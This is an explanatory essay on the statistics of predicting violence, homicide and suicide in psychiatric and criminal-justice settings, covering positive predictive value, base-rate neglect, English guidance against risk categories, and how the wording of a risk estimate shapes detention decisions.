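Criminologists have tried to predict homicide using much larger sets of records, and in a group where it is more common. In *Forecasting Murder within a Population of Probationers and Parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) studied tens of thousands of people on probation or parole in Philadelphia to predict who would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. About 1 in 100 were, roughly 50 times the yearly rate that Ryan and colleagues used for treated patients, although part of the difference comes from including attempts.

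Berk and colleagues used a method called a random forest, in which a computer builds hundreds of decision trees, each from a different random sample of the records. Each tree sorts people through a series of questions, such as their age and past offences, and ends with a prediction. The computer then combines the predictions by a vote. The method can detect combinations that a checklist with fixed points would miss, for example if an early first offence matters much more for a man of 20 than for a man of 50.

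Berk and colleagues kept the model from predicting "no" for nearly everyone by building in a cost ratio, which sets how many false positives are as bad as one missed killer. A ratio of ten to one, for instance, corresponds to a threshold probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%. About ten in every eleven people just above that threshold will be false positives.

A threshold of 9% is much easier to reach in Philadelphia than in a psychiatric clinic. To reach it, a person's record has to raise the odds about tenfold if the base rate is 1 in 100, but about a thousandfold if the base rate is 1 in 10,000.

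Even so, most of the people the Philadelphia model flagged did not go on to face such a charge. The forecasts were meant to help the probation department decide whom to supervise most closely, and a low PPV is easier to accept for that purpose than for detention. Charges are also an imperfect measure of who has tried to kill someone. If police solve more shootings in some neighbourhoods than in others, the model will partly predict where people get caught.

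In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents it had obtained through freedom of information requests about a British Ministry of Justice programme. The programme was originally called the Homicide Prediction Project, but the ministry had since renamed it "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". Ministry researchers were studying whether combining police records with prison and probation data could improve predictions of who would commit serious violence.

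Statewatch and the ministry disagreed about whose records the project used. Statewatch said the documents also covered people without convictions, including victims of crime, and sensitive information about mental health and self-harm. The ministry said it had used data only on people with at least one conviction. It described the project as research and promised to publish a report. To judge whether the extra data helped, outsiders would need to know both how many killers the model identified and how many people it wrongly flagged.

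### Starting from a specific warning

Threat assessment avoids part of this problem because it does not screen a whole group. The US Secret Service developed it to protect public figures, and police forces and schools now use it to prevent mass killings. It begins when someone does something worrying, such as telling a classmate about a planned attack. Assessors then investigate whether that person has chosen a target, obtained a weapon or made other preparations. They can act within days on what they find and keep checking whether the danger has changed.

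People reported for planning an attack are probably much more likely to carry one out than people in the general population. There is often a warning to report. In a 2002 study of 37 school attacks, the Secret Service and the US Department of Education found that someone else had known of the attacker's idea or plan beforehand in about four-fifths of cases. Like the 94% in the English study of killers, this figure comes only from people who did attack. It leaves out pupils who talked about an attack but never carried one out, so it cannot give a PPV. Assessors will still investigate many people who would never have hurt anyone, but an interview and a search for weapons do far less harm to them than months in a locked ward.

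## Should services stop sorting patients into risk categories?

Threat assessment begins with a warning about one person, but many mental health services assess every patient and record each one as low, medium or high risk. This practice, called risk stratification, can influence who gets a bed or a follow-up appointment and who goes home. Some psychiatrists have argued for years that services should abandon it. English health authorities now agree that services should stop using it for suicide risk, but not for the risk of violence.

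### The case against categories

Ryan and colleagues compare risk categories to car insurance. An insurer sorts drivers by age, address and driving record, and can estimate fairly well how many in each group will crash. It does not try to predict which drivers will crash, and selling them policies does not prevent crashes. Psychiatric services sort patients in much the same way, but they use the categories to try to prevent harm. Where a high-risk driver pays a higher premium, a high-risk patient gets a longer stay in hospital, more medication or closer supervision, without having chosen to be categorised. The false positives are subject to the same measures, although they would not have been violent.

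The argument for stopping rests on three claims: most people rated high risk never commit the act, many of the acts come from people rated low risk, and sorting patients takes care away from some who need it. In the test of the MacArthur tool, about two-thirds of the patients rated high risk were not violent. Nine of the 28 violent patients were rated low risk, so a service that concentrated on the high-risk group would have overlooked them. The tool correctly rated another 93 patients as low risk, but Ryan and colleagues point out that these patients gained nothing from the rating and probably would have received less staff time because of it.

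A low rating could also keep very ill people out of treatment. When Ryan and colleagues were writing, Australian law let doctors treat a mentally ill person without consent only if the person seemed likely to harm themselves or someone else. Ryan and colleagues would instead allow such treatment when a patient lacks the capacity to make the decision, the rule doctors already follow for physical illness. They argue that clinicians can assess capacity reliably and without predicting anything. Everyone else would receive care according to need and with their consent, and clinicians would still warn anyone a patient had threatened.

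Silva (2020), in *The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment*, describes the drawbacks of the ratings in secure hospitals. NHS England, which funded this care, required staff to complete an HCR-20 for every patient, even those with no history of violence, and to update it every six months. Psychologists spent dozens of hours reading notes, partly because they feared blame if something went wrong. They often updated the assessment after the team had already made its decisions. Mentally ill prisoners waited for treatment while hospitals kept patients whom staff were afraid to discharge.

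This is one clinician's account, and it does not measure how much treatment the paperwork displaced. Silva adds that the only randomised trial of a structured judgement tool found no reduction in violence. But that trial tested the START on outpatients, so it is weak evidence about the HCR-20 in secure hospitals.

Silva wants services to stop sorting patients by their risk of violence and to stop writing formulations, but would keep short structured assessments. Silva thinks it is not very useful to know that a man who has been violent might be violent again if he gets drunk, feels threatened or stops taking his medication. That objection is only partly convincing. Nobody could predict the next assault from such a statement, but staff can do something about drinking and missed medication.

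### Why so many suicides occur among "low-risk" patients

Researchers have tested the case against risk categories most thoroughly on suicide. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) combined 37 studies that had divided patients into high-risk and lower-risk groups. The studies followed 315,309 people for about five years on average, during which 3,114 died by suicide. A high-risk rating had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%.

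The next table applies those figures to 10,000 patients, assuming that 2% of them die by suicide over the five years.

| | Died by suicide | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 112 | 2,058 | 2,170 |
| Rated lower risk | 88 | 7,742 | 7,830 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The rating is informative, because 5.2% of the high-risk patients die by suicide, compared with 1.1% of the others. The pooled rates in the studies themselves were similar, at 5.5% and 0.9%. But the lower-risk group is more than three times as large, so it accounts for 88 of the 200 deaths. A service that helped only high-risk patients would offer nothing to 44% of those who go on to die by suicide.

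Moving the cut-off would ease one of these problems only by making the other worse.

These figures may overstate how well the ratings predict suicide. Large and colleagues found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and adjusting for this lowered the pooled odds ratio from 4.8 to 3.2. However, the ratings would look less accurate than they were if staff had prevented suicides among the high-risk patients, and the studies recorded too little about treatment to show how often this happened.

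### Four decades of trying to predict suicide

In 1983 the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny published a study of 4,800 inpatients at a veterans' hospital in Houston, 67 of whom died by suicide within five years. He also calculated the PPV that hypothetical tests would have on his unit, where about 500 in every 100,000 patients died by suicide each year. Carter, Milner and colleagues (2018) report in *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* that he found a PPV of only 33% for a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and about 2% for one with a more realistic sensitivity of 50% and specificity of 90%.

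Real tests have done little better than Pokorny's realistic one. Carter and colleagues combined 70 studies of questionnaires, biological tests and statistical scales, and found a pooled PPV for suicide of 5.5%. This matches the figure from Large and colleagues, but the two reviews share many studies, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Many of the studies also followed patients for well over a year, and the PPV for a single year would be lower. *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk* reviewed 15 tools and found PPVs for suicide mostly between 1% and 13%. None of the tools reached the modest target of 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity.

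Self-harm is much more common than suicide, and the pooled PPV for it was 26%. But in the 16 evaluations that Carter and colleagues judged high quality, the PPV was only 16.1%. About 16.3% of hospital patients treated for self-harm repeat it within a year, so a flag from one of these scales may add almost nothing to what the hospital already knows about a patient.

One biological test, which measures a chemical in the spinal fluid, seemed to do better, with a pooled PPV for suicide of 21%. However, an average of 17% of the patients in those studies died by suicide, compared with about 0.5% of ordinary psychiatric inpatients in the year after discharge. The PPV was therefore high mostly because the studies used patients with an unusually high risk of suicide.

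Large and colleagues found no improvement in prediction over time. The pooled odds ratio was 4.9 in samples from studies published before 2000 and 4.6 in those published later. They thought computer models using large sets of records might eventually do better, and mentioned one for US soldiers admitted to psychiatric hospitals that had an odds ratio of 22. But only 68 of the 53,769 soldiers, or 0.13%, died by suicide within a year. Even with odds 22 times those of the other soldiers, fewer than 3% of the model's high-risk group can have died by suicide.

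*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a review by Belsher and colleagues, covers 64 statistical models from 17 cohort studies with more than 14 million participants in five countries. Most of the models had an overall accuracy of at least 80% but a PPV for suicide of 1% or less. Belsher and colleagues conclude that the models' accuracy in predicting a future event is "near 0".

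A low PPV alone is not a good reason to stop sorting patients, because a PPV below 1% can still be many times the base rate. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports on a model that uses electronic health records and has an AUC of 0.86. After visits to mental health specialists, the patients with the top 5% of scores accounted for 48% of the suicide deaths. Only 0.26% of these patients, or about 1 in 385, died by suicide within 90 days, but that was nearly ten times the average rate. However, a hospital could not justify admitting 385 people to protect one of them, and about half of the deaths would still occur among the other 95% of patients.

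*Suicide prediction models* (2019) reviews existing tools and the criticism of them, and describes the tools as suboptimal. *Suicide risk assessment* (2026) still describes prediction as too weak to guide clinical decisions about individuals.

### What the authorities in England advise

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which publishes clinical guidelines for England, advised in 2011 against using risk tools to predict suicide. NICE's *Self-harm* (2024), a guideline first issued in 2022, repeats that advice and also advises against "global risk stratification into low, medium or high risk". Under the guideline, staff should not use either method to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. They should instead assess what the person needs and how to keep them safe, and include a "risk formulation" in every psychosocial assessment.

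NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, published in April 2025, applies to all mental health practitioners in England. It describes static risk stratification as "still widespread" and "unacceptable". Staff should not call anyone low, medium or high risk, and services should remove these categories from their electronic records. Instead, clinicians and patients should discuss what makes suicidal feelings stronger or weaker, then write a safety plan together. The plan might list warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps such as locking away medicines. RCPsych (2025), the UK's professional body for psychiatrists, welcomed the move away from "tick-box risk assessments".

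NHS England relies heavily on what it calls the low-risk paradox. Of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff had assessed four of those five as having low or no risk at their last contact. NHS England takes this 80% figure as proof that tools and categories do not work, but proving that also requires the share of all patients whom staff rate as low or no risk. If that share is also 80%, the ratings have no predictive value. If it is 95%, the remaining 5% of patients account for 20% of the suicides, and their risk is nearly five times that of the others. In either case, a low rating would be a bad reason to send someone away without help.

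NHS England made a simpler mistake in *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), which asked training bodies to promote the NICE guideline. According to the letter, a PPV below 5% means that suicide risk tools "are wrong over 95% of the time". It means that over 95% of the people they flag do not die by suicide. In the table above, the rating is wrong for about 21% of all patients. That error rate does not justify using the rating, because predicting that nobody would die by suicide would be wrong for only 2%.

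*Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, by Seyedsalehi and Fazel, argues that NICE went too far by drawing strong conclusions from an evidence review that included very few studies. Fazel has a stake in the question because he has helped to develop several risk tools, but the criticism of NICE's certainty is fair. It is a weaker defence of the tools themselves, because the much larger reviews by Carter and by Large and their colleagues also found low PPVs.

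In *Risk is dead. Long live risk*, Huber, Greiner and colleagues (2025) welcome the NHS England guidance but also want to drop the term "risk formulation". They worry that the term will encourage clinicians to keep trying to predict suicide under another name. They would keep formulation as a way of understanding a patient's distress and planning care.

Neither NICE nor NHS England has extended this advice to violence. NHS England's guidance lists harm to others among the risks that need "different principles and processes". NICE's 2015 guideline on violence and aggression suggests that staff on psychiatric wards consider using short checklists to predict violence. If Silva's account is right, NHS England still required secure hospitals in 2020 to rate the same patients for violence twice a year.

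### When a low PPV is good enough

Carter and colleagues accept that the PPV a service needs depends on what it plans to do. Involuntary admission would generally require a very high PPV because it is intrusive and expensive, its benefits are unclear, and people can lose their jobs as a result. A brief, effective community treatment that is unlikely to harm anyone might be worthwhile at a lower PPV. The threshold probability is a numerical version of the same idea.

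The health records model could help a service decide which patients should get a cheap intervention, such as a phone call. Suppose a service telephones 1,000 patients whose scores are in the top 5%. Without the calls, about 54 of them would attempt suicide within 90 days, compared with about 6 in 1,000 patients chosen at random. If the calls prevented one attempt in ten in either group, they would prevent about five among the high scorers and fewer than one in the random group. Nearly 95% of the high scorers would not have attempted suicide in that period anyway, but most of them would lose only a few minutes.

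The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs a programme called REACH VET. Each month, a statistical model identifies the roughly 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk of suicide, and clinicians review their care and contact them. An evaluation published in 2021 linked the programme to more outpatient appointments, more safety plans and fewer recorded suicide attempts, but found no reduction in deaths from suicide. Because the department did not assign veterans to the programme at random, other differences between the groups could explain some of these results. Suicide is also rare enough that the evaluation could have missed a modest reduction in deaths.

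In an economic analysis also published in 2021, Ross and colleagues estimated the accuracy a suicide risk model would need to be cost-effective in American primary care. At a specificity of 95%, it would need a sensitivity of about 17% to justify follow-up contact and about 36% to justify cognitive behavioural therapy. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports a sensitivity of 48% for suicide attempts at almost the same specificity, among primary care patients with a mental health diagnosis. Existing models may therefore be accurate enough for these uses, provided the treatments work as well in ordinary clinics as Ross and colleagues assumed.

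This is a good argument for giving high scorers extra care. But the critics mainly object to taking ordinary care away from everyone else, which the argument does not justify. Carter and colleagues point out that some psychological treatments reduce repeated self-harm even when hospitals offer them to all patients who have harmed themselves. A hospital that can afford to treat all these patients does not need a score to decide who gets treatment.

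### Percentages instead of categories

Services could also keep the estimate of risk and drop the category. OxMIS, a companion to the OxMIV violence calculator, gives the percentage chance that someone with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder will die by suicide within a year. Whiting and Fazel note in *How accurate are suicide risk prediction models?* that doctors already use prediction models widely for heart disease and cancer.

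With a percentage, clinicians can apply different thresholds to different decisions. They might telephone a patient whose risk is 0.5% but consider admission only when the risk is far higher. They can't do this with the word "high" alone, because it can mean a risk of 1% or 50%.

Giving a percentage instead of a category does not make suicide easier to foresee, and a service with limited staff still needs a cut-off to decide whom to call. The percentages must also be well calibrated for the patients concerned. NHS England points out that suicidal impulses can change within minutes. A nurse cannot use an estimate for the whole year to judge whether a patient can safely go home tonight, but a service could still use it to decide who should have regular contact over the coming months.

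### What clinicians would do without tools

Staff who stop using tools and categories still have to decide whom to see first. NICE tells family doctors to prioritize referring people whose distress or suicidal intent is increasing. NHS England suggests that a worried clinician tell colleagues, "I'm very concerned about their safety today". Both are sensible, but they also involve sorting patients by risk.

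For self-harm, the evidence suggests that clinicians lose little by giving up scales. *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items* cites an English study in which ratings by clinicians and by patients themselves predicted repeat self-harm better than the scales did. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* summarises research in which most scales did no better than those ratings and some did considerably worse. *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* reports an AUC of 0.74 for clinicians' ratings, and none of the scales it tested exceeded that. The same paper suggests that a scale might still remind less experienced staff what to ask.

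Clinicians' judgement also has serious limits. *Analysis and evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence on suicide risk assessment*, which defends risk stratification, cites a sensitivity below 25% for clinical judgement alone. This is compatible with an AUC of 0.74, because clinicians may rank patients fairly well but class so few as high risk that they miss most of those who harm themselves.

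Falling back on unaided judgement is more worrying when predicting violence. In Steadman's New York study, police arrested almost the same share of defendants whether or not psychiatrists had rated them dangerous. Ryan and colleagues accept that tools are generally more accurate than clinical opinion, but argue that clinicians should not base decisions on either. Clinicians can avoid both when a patient asks for treatment, and capacity might replace risk as the test for treating someone without consent. Avoiding both is much harder for a tribunal deciding whether to release a man who has killed someone, because it has to form some view of what he might do next.

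### How suicide differs from violence

Most people rated high risk for suicide or homicide will never commit the act. Better tools would not change this soon, since even a hypothetical tool more accurate than any real one produced mostly false positives for rare acts when Large and Ryan applied it to schizophrenia. For violence in general, the share of flagged people who go on to be violent depends on the group. In the samples that Fazel and colleagues reviewed, largely from prisons and secure hospitals, the median PPV was 41% when moderate ratings counted as flags, and in a quarter of the samples it was about 60% or more. In ordinary psychiatric clinics, where the base rate is much lower, the PPV could be 6% or less.

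The share of acts by people rated low risk depends largely on the cut-off. It was 44% in the suicide example and about a third with the MacArthur tool. It was only 8% for the violence tools that Fazel and colleagues reviewed, because those tools flagged nearly three-quarters of everyone assessed. A critic can fairly object to the missed cases at a strict cut-off or to the false positives at a loose one, but no single tool has both the most missed cases and the most false positives.

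The case for abandoning risk categories depends most on the claim that they take care away from people who need it, but that claim has the least evidence. Studies of accuracy cannot settle it, because it concerns how services spend their time and money. Large and colleagues argue that categories are useful only if high-risk patients should get some treatment that low-risk patients should not, and only if using the categories reduces suicide. Researchers could test whether categories take care away from those who need it by comparing services that use them with similar services that have stopped. Until they do, the case for change is strongest in services that send low-rated patients home without care. It is weakest where everyone gets good care and a high rating adds a telephone call.

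Suicide and violence also differ in whom an intervention is meant to protect. When a service offers a safety plan to someone who would not have attempted suicide, that person gives up time for a plan meant to protect them, and can usually decline it. But if a hospital detains someone who would not have been violent, that patient loses months of freedom for the sake of other people. Ryan and colleagues describe such patients as carrying the burden of risk for the whole community. Involuntary admission to prevent suicide falls in between, because it is meant to benefit the patient but still takes away their freedom.

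Missed cases also harm different people. A suicidal patient wrongly sent home may die, whereas the victim of a violent patient wrongly released may be a relative or a stranger who had no say in the decision. This gives the authorities a reason to be more cautious about giving up predictions of violence than predictions of suicide, even though being wrongly labelled violent does a patient more harm. Treatment for drug misuse or help finding housing creates much less conflict between the patient's interests and other people's safety, because it can benefit a patient who would never have hurt anyone.

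## Do clinicians and judges take base rates into account?

Clinicians and judges have to interpret a risk estimate, whether a service records it as a category or a percentage. Psychologists have found that many people give the base rate too little weight when they work out a probability, and that the wording of a finished estimate can change what they decide. Giving counts of people instead of percentages helps people take the base rate into account, but in some experiments it has also made clinicians more likely to keep a patient in hospital.

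### Engineers, lawyers and taxis

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran the first controlled experiments on whether people take base rates into account, and reported them in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They gave participants short personality sketches of men drawn at random from a group of engineers and lawyers, and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer. They told some participants that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others the reverse. The odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been more than five times as high with 70 engineers as with 30, but the average probability estimates were 55% with 70 engineers and 50% with 30.

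Participants who had no sketch used the proportions correctly. Those who read a sketch with no clues about the man's profession put the chance that he was an engineer at about 50%, whichever group he came from. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge by how closely a description resembles their idea of a typical engineer. A clinician who asks how closely a patient resembles a typical violent man may make the same mistake.

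Another problem from Kahneman and Tversky became the standard test of base-rate neglect. In a city where 85% of taxis are Blue and 15% are Green, a taxi hits someone at night and drives off. A witness says it was Green. The court finds that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 taxis, the witness would call 29 Green, made up of 12 of the 15 Green ones and 17 of the 85 Blue ones. The chance that the taxi was Green is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%.

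When Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, gave this problem to students and university applicants in Jerusalem, the median answer was 80%. Only about 10% of the answers were close to the correct 41%. Changing the order of the facts or the proportion of Blue taxis made little difference. Bar-Hillel explains that because the witness is right 80% of the time, this identification seems to have an 80% chance of being right. A judge would make a similar mistake by subtracting a risk tool's false-positive rate from 100% and treating the result as the defendant's risk.

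People also neglect base rates in problems that don't involve a witness. Bar-Hillel told 37 people that suicide is three times as common among single young adults as among married ones, and that 80% of young adults are married. She asked how many of 100 suicides would be single people. The answer is 43, but the median response was 75, which would be right only if the two groups were the same size. Someone who hears that psychosis greatly raises the odds of homicide could similarly assume that people with psychosis commit most homicides, although they commit only a small share.

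Bar-Hillel argues that people ignore the base rate because they think it is irrelevant. She cites an experiment by Lyon and Slovic that gave participants three written arguments about whether the base rate and the witness mattered in the taxi problem. Half chose the argument that only the witness mattered, even though another correctly explained why both did. She also found that people were more willing to use a base rate if they could see it as a cause of the outcome. A parole board may therefore pay more attention to a low rate of reoffending if the report explains what keeps it low, such as close supervision after release.

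### Was the problem exaggerated?

In *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996), the psychologist Jonathan Koehler argued that researchers had overstated these results. He found that people in most experiments used base rates to some extent, which varied with the task. Even the engineer experiment showed a small effect, with estimates rising from 50% to 55%. People used base rates more when they had learned them from experience or could think of them as frequencies.

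Koehler also questioned whether Bayes' rule gives the right answer outside the laboratory, where base rates are often unreliable or out of date and several may apply to the same person. *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996), a commentary published with his article, adds that real information is not labelled as either a base rate or a fact about the individual. For example, a psychiatric patient's previous conviction is a fact about him, but it also places him in a group with a known rate of violence.

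These are good reasons not to say that people always ignore base rates, but they are less reassuring about violence, because clinicians have little chance to learn its base rate from experience. Detention hides false positives, and a killing by a released patient attracts wide attention, which could make such killings seem more common than they are.

Medical training did not prevent the error in a well-known Harvard study. In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. Assuming the test detects every case, the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95%. According to a New England Journal of Medicine blog post, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby later put the same question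 to Stanford students, and 3 of 25 answered correctly.

### The same problem in percentages and in counts

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that much of the difficulty comes from stating the problems in percentages. They rewrote problems like this one in natural frequencies, the counts someone would get by observing a group and recording what happened to each member. The table shows one of their problems, about breast cancer screening, in both forms.

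| In percentages | In natural frequencies |
|---|---|
| 1% of the women screened have breast cancer. | Of every 1,000 women screened, 10 have breast cancer. |
| Of those who have it, 80% test positive. | Of these 10, 8 test positive. |
| Of those who do not have it, 9.6% test positive. | Of the other 990, 95 test positive. |
| What is the chance that a woman who tests positive has breast cancer? | How many of the women who test positive have breast cancer? |

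The answer is 8 out of 103, or about 8%. A reader given the percentages has to multiply 80% by 1%, multiply 9.6% by 99%, and then combine the results. A reader given the counts only has to add 8 and 95. The counts already reflect the base rate, since the 95 is large mainly because so many women do not have cancer. Counts lose this advantage if they do not come from a single group. Someone told that "80 of every 100 women with cancer" and "96 of every 1,000 women without it" test positive still has to account for the base rate separately.

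Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 such problems to 60 students. The students solved 16% of the problems by Bayesian reasoning when the numbers were given as percentages, and 46% when they were given as natural frequencies (counts). *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* cites later research in which counts also helped doctors and patients.

The results are less impressive when many studies are combined. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, presented a meta-analysis of 20 years of research, which they published in full in 2017. On average, 4% of participants solved the problems when they used percentages and 24% when they used natural frequencies. Even with natural frequencies, about three-quarters of people got the wrong answer.

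Some people who are given counts still fail because they do not use them. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) found that many participants turned the counts back into percentages and then got lost in the calculation. Others may lack the basic arithmetic. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a study of 342 college students, found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. It is therefore safer for an expert witness to give the court both the counts and the PPV than to give only the components and leave the judge to calculate it.

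### "20 out of 100" or "20%"

In these experiments, participants have to work out the probability themselves, whereas a clinician deciding whether to discharge a patient often starts with someone else's estimate. Telling the clinician that 20 out of every 100 similar patients will be violent should then have the same effect as saying that the patient has a 20% chance of being violent.

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, tested whether forensic psychologists and psychiatrists take base rates into account. They mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, and 409 replied. The clinicians read case summaries of hospital patients and judged the risk that each patient would harm someone within six months of discharge. In other experiments in the series, clinicians read another expert's estimate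 of the risk posed by a patient called Mr Jones.

The later paper *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2003) gives the results of the discharge experiment. Of the clinicians who read that 20 out of every 100 patients like Mr Jones would be violent, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those who read that patients like him had a 20% chance of being violent. Clinicians also considered him more dangerous when the report gave the risk as "10 out of 100" instead of "10%".

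In follow-up studies, people described what each wording brought to mind. The percentage tended to make them picture one man who would probably not hurt anyone, while the count made them picture violent patients, such as "Some guy going crazy and killing someone". Slovic and colleagues use the term "imaging the numerator" for picturing the 20 patients who will be violent and forgetting the 80 who will not.

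They cite experiments on other subjects in which people showed the same habit. People who were offered a dollar for drawing a red jelly bean often chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over one with 1 in 10. In another experiment, participants judged a disease that kills 1,286 of every 10,000 people to be more dangerous than one that kills 24.14% of the population, although the second is nearly twice as deadly.

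Wording can also affect the clinician's own estimate. Clinicians in the 2000 study judged patients less likely to be violent when the answer scale offered finer distinctions among small probabilities. Teaching them how to make such judgements did not remove the effect. Slovic and Monahan (1995), in *Probability, danger, and coercion*, had already found that young adults' estimates depended heavily on the answer scale. A clinician's "20%" may therefore partly reflect the form used. A statistical tool avoids this problem because it calculates the percentage from the patient's score.

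The difference between 41% and 21% is large, but most of the Academy's members did not reply to the questionnaire, and those who did were deciding about a patient described on paper. Monahan, Slovic and others tested the effect again in *Communicating Violence Risk* (2002), a survey of 226 experienced clinical psychologists. They reasoned that if counts work by making violence easier to picture, a vivid description of the violence should also make clinicians more cautious. Both counts and vivid descriptions made psychologists more cautious, but only those who worked in forensic facilities.

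Those psychologists may picture an attack more easily because they work with patients who have committed one. But an effect in one subgroup could also be due to chance, so it supports the theory less strongly than an effect across the whole sample would have.

### How judges and jurors respond

In many cases, a judge or jury decides after clinicians give their advice. In a University of Alabama dissertation also called *Communicating violence risk*, 403 American judges ruled on a hypothetical civil commitment. Each judge read one of ten versions of the case. Some versions included a prediction of violence, given as a category, a percentage or a count, while others only described the patient's risk factors or explained how to manage them. Judges who read a prediction ruled more strictly than the others, but those given counts were no stricter than those given percentages.

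About 80 judges read each type of message, which gave the study a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one among clinicians, though it could have missed a smaller one. Only 18% of the judges contacted took part. Judges considered the risk category more useful as evidence than the other two kinds of prediction, which is worrying because the rate of violence among people rated "high risk" varies widely.

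In *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, Scurich and John (2011) described the same risk in two ways and asked people whether to commit a hypothetical patient. Those told that he had a 26% probability of being violent generally chose to commit him, while those told that he had a 74% probability of not being violent generally chose to release him. The effect was strongest at moderate levels of risk, where the decision is likely to be close.

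This fits the explanation that people focus on whichever group the report mentions. It also shows that using percentages doesn't prevent this. An expert could truthfully report the 26% to support detaining a patient or the 74% to support releasing him.

Prospective jurors also drew different conclusions from the same score in a 2014 experiment with a revised version of the Static-99, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports*. Their conclusions depended on whether the expert gave a risk category, compared the offender's risk with that of others, or reported reoffending rates from a reference group.

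*‘He seems odd’* (2021), a study of 427 mock jurors, notes that in earlier research both mock and real jurors gave little weight to statistical estimates when deciding whether to commit sexual offenders. Bar-Hillel's explanation may apply here too, if jurors think a rate for other offenders is irrelevant to the man they are judging. The wording of an estimate may matter more in short written cases, where participants have little else to go on, than in a long trial.

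American courts usually let clinicians raise or lower a statistical estimate of risk using their own judgement. In *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors’ Decisions*, such adjustments affected whether mock jurors voted for commitment. If a clinician neglects the base rate when making the adjustment, the jury may act on the error without knowing it. A report that gives the original figure, the adjusted figure and the reason for the change would at least let the other side challenge the adjustment.

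### Giving both numbers

Research on natural frequencies and research on discharge decisions test different tasks, though they seem to support opposite recommendations. The breast cancer problem gives counts of women who test positive both with and without cancer, so the false positives are hard to overlook. The statement "20 out of 100 patients will be violent" mentions only the violent patients, and the reader has to work out that the other 80 will not be. The natural remedy is to keep the counts and mention both groups.

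For the hospital in the earlier example, where 40 of every 1,000 patients will be violent, a report based on the VRAG could say:

> The tool rated this patient as high risk. It gives that rating to about 384 of every 1,000 patients here. About 29 of those 384 will commit a violent act within the period assessed, and about 355 will not. That is a risk of about 8%, compared with 4% for all patients in this hospital.

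A judge reading this can see, without calculating anything, that there are false positives and that the rating doubles the risk. The report should also state the period and the kinds of violence it covers. If the hospital has not checked the tool's accuracy on its own patients, the report should say so, because the counts can make an estimate from other patients look like a record of what happened at that hospital.

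The evidence for giving both numbers comes mostly from medicine. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) reports a survey of doctors in Geneva and recently discharged hospital patients. The researchers described a hypothetical treatment's results as deaths, survival or the relative reduction in deaths. The wording affected doctors about as much as patients, and both groups made the most accurate decisions when they saw all three figures. But the respondents were judging how well a treatment worked, which is less frightening than deciding whether to release someone who might attack a stranger.

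Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* summarises a 2019 study of 155 people who had served on criminal juries. It recommends that experts present the risk in several formats, along with a plan for managing it, so that jurors do not overestimate the danger. This also supports giving more than one figure, but the research tested a broader package of information, so it does not isolate the effect of adding the number of people who will not be violent.

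Graphs may help people who struggle with numbers. *Using Graphs to Improve Violence Risk Communication* asked 442 students to recommend security levels for two offenders whose risk differed by one category. The less numerate students were most likely to assign the riskier offender to higher security when they saw a bar graph of probabilities. The graph helped them distinguish the two offenders, but the result doesn't show that they chose the right level of security for either one. A graph could also make someone overreact to a small difference.

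A direct test of the combined report would give clinicians and judges the same case but vary whether they read the number of people who will be violent, the number who will not, or both. It should include cases with low base rates, where readers are most likely to overlook the false positives. Until there is good evidence from such tests, a board can protect itself to some extent by agreeing, before it reads the report, on the lowest risk that would justify detention. Its members would then have to explain any decision to detain a man when the risk is written as "20 out of 100" if they would have released him at "20%".

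## How many false positives are acceptable when people are detained to prevent violence?

When a board sets the lowest risk that justifies detention, it also sets how many harmless people it will hold for each violent one. If the minimum is 25%, then of every 100 people held at exactly that risk, 25 would have been violent and 75 would not, so the board accepts three false positives for each true positive. For a minimum risk of p, the number of false positives per true positive is (1 − p) ÷ p.

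| Minimum risk for detention | False positives per true positive at that risk |
|---|---|
| 91% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |

By the threshold formula, the right-hand column also gives the relative harm of the two errors. A board that detains people who have a 10% risk of violence must think releasing a violent person is at least nine times as bad as detaining a harmless one.

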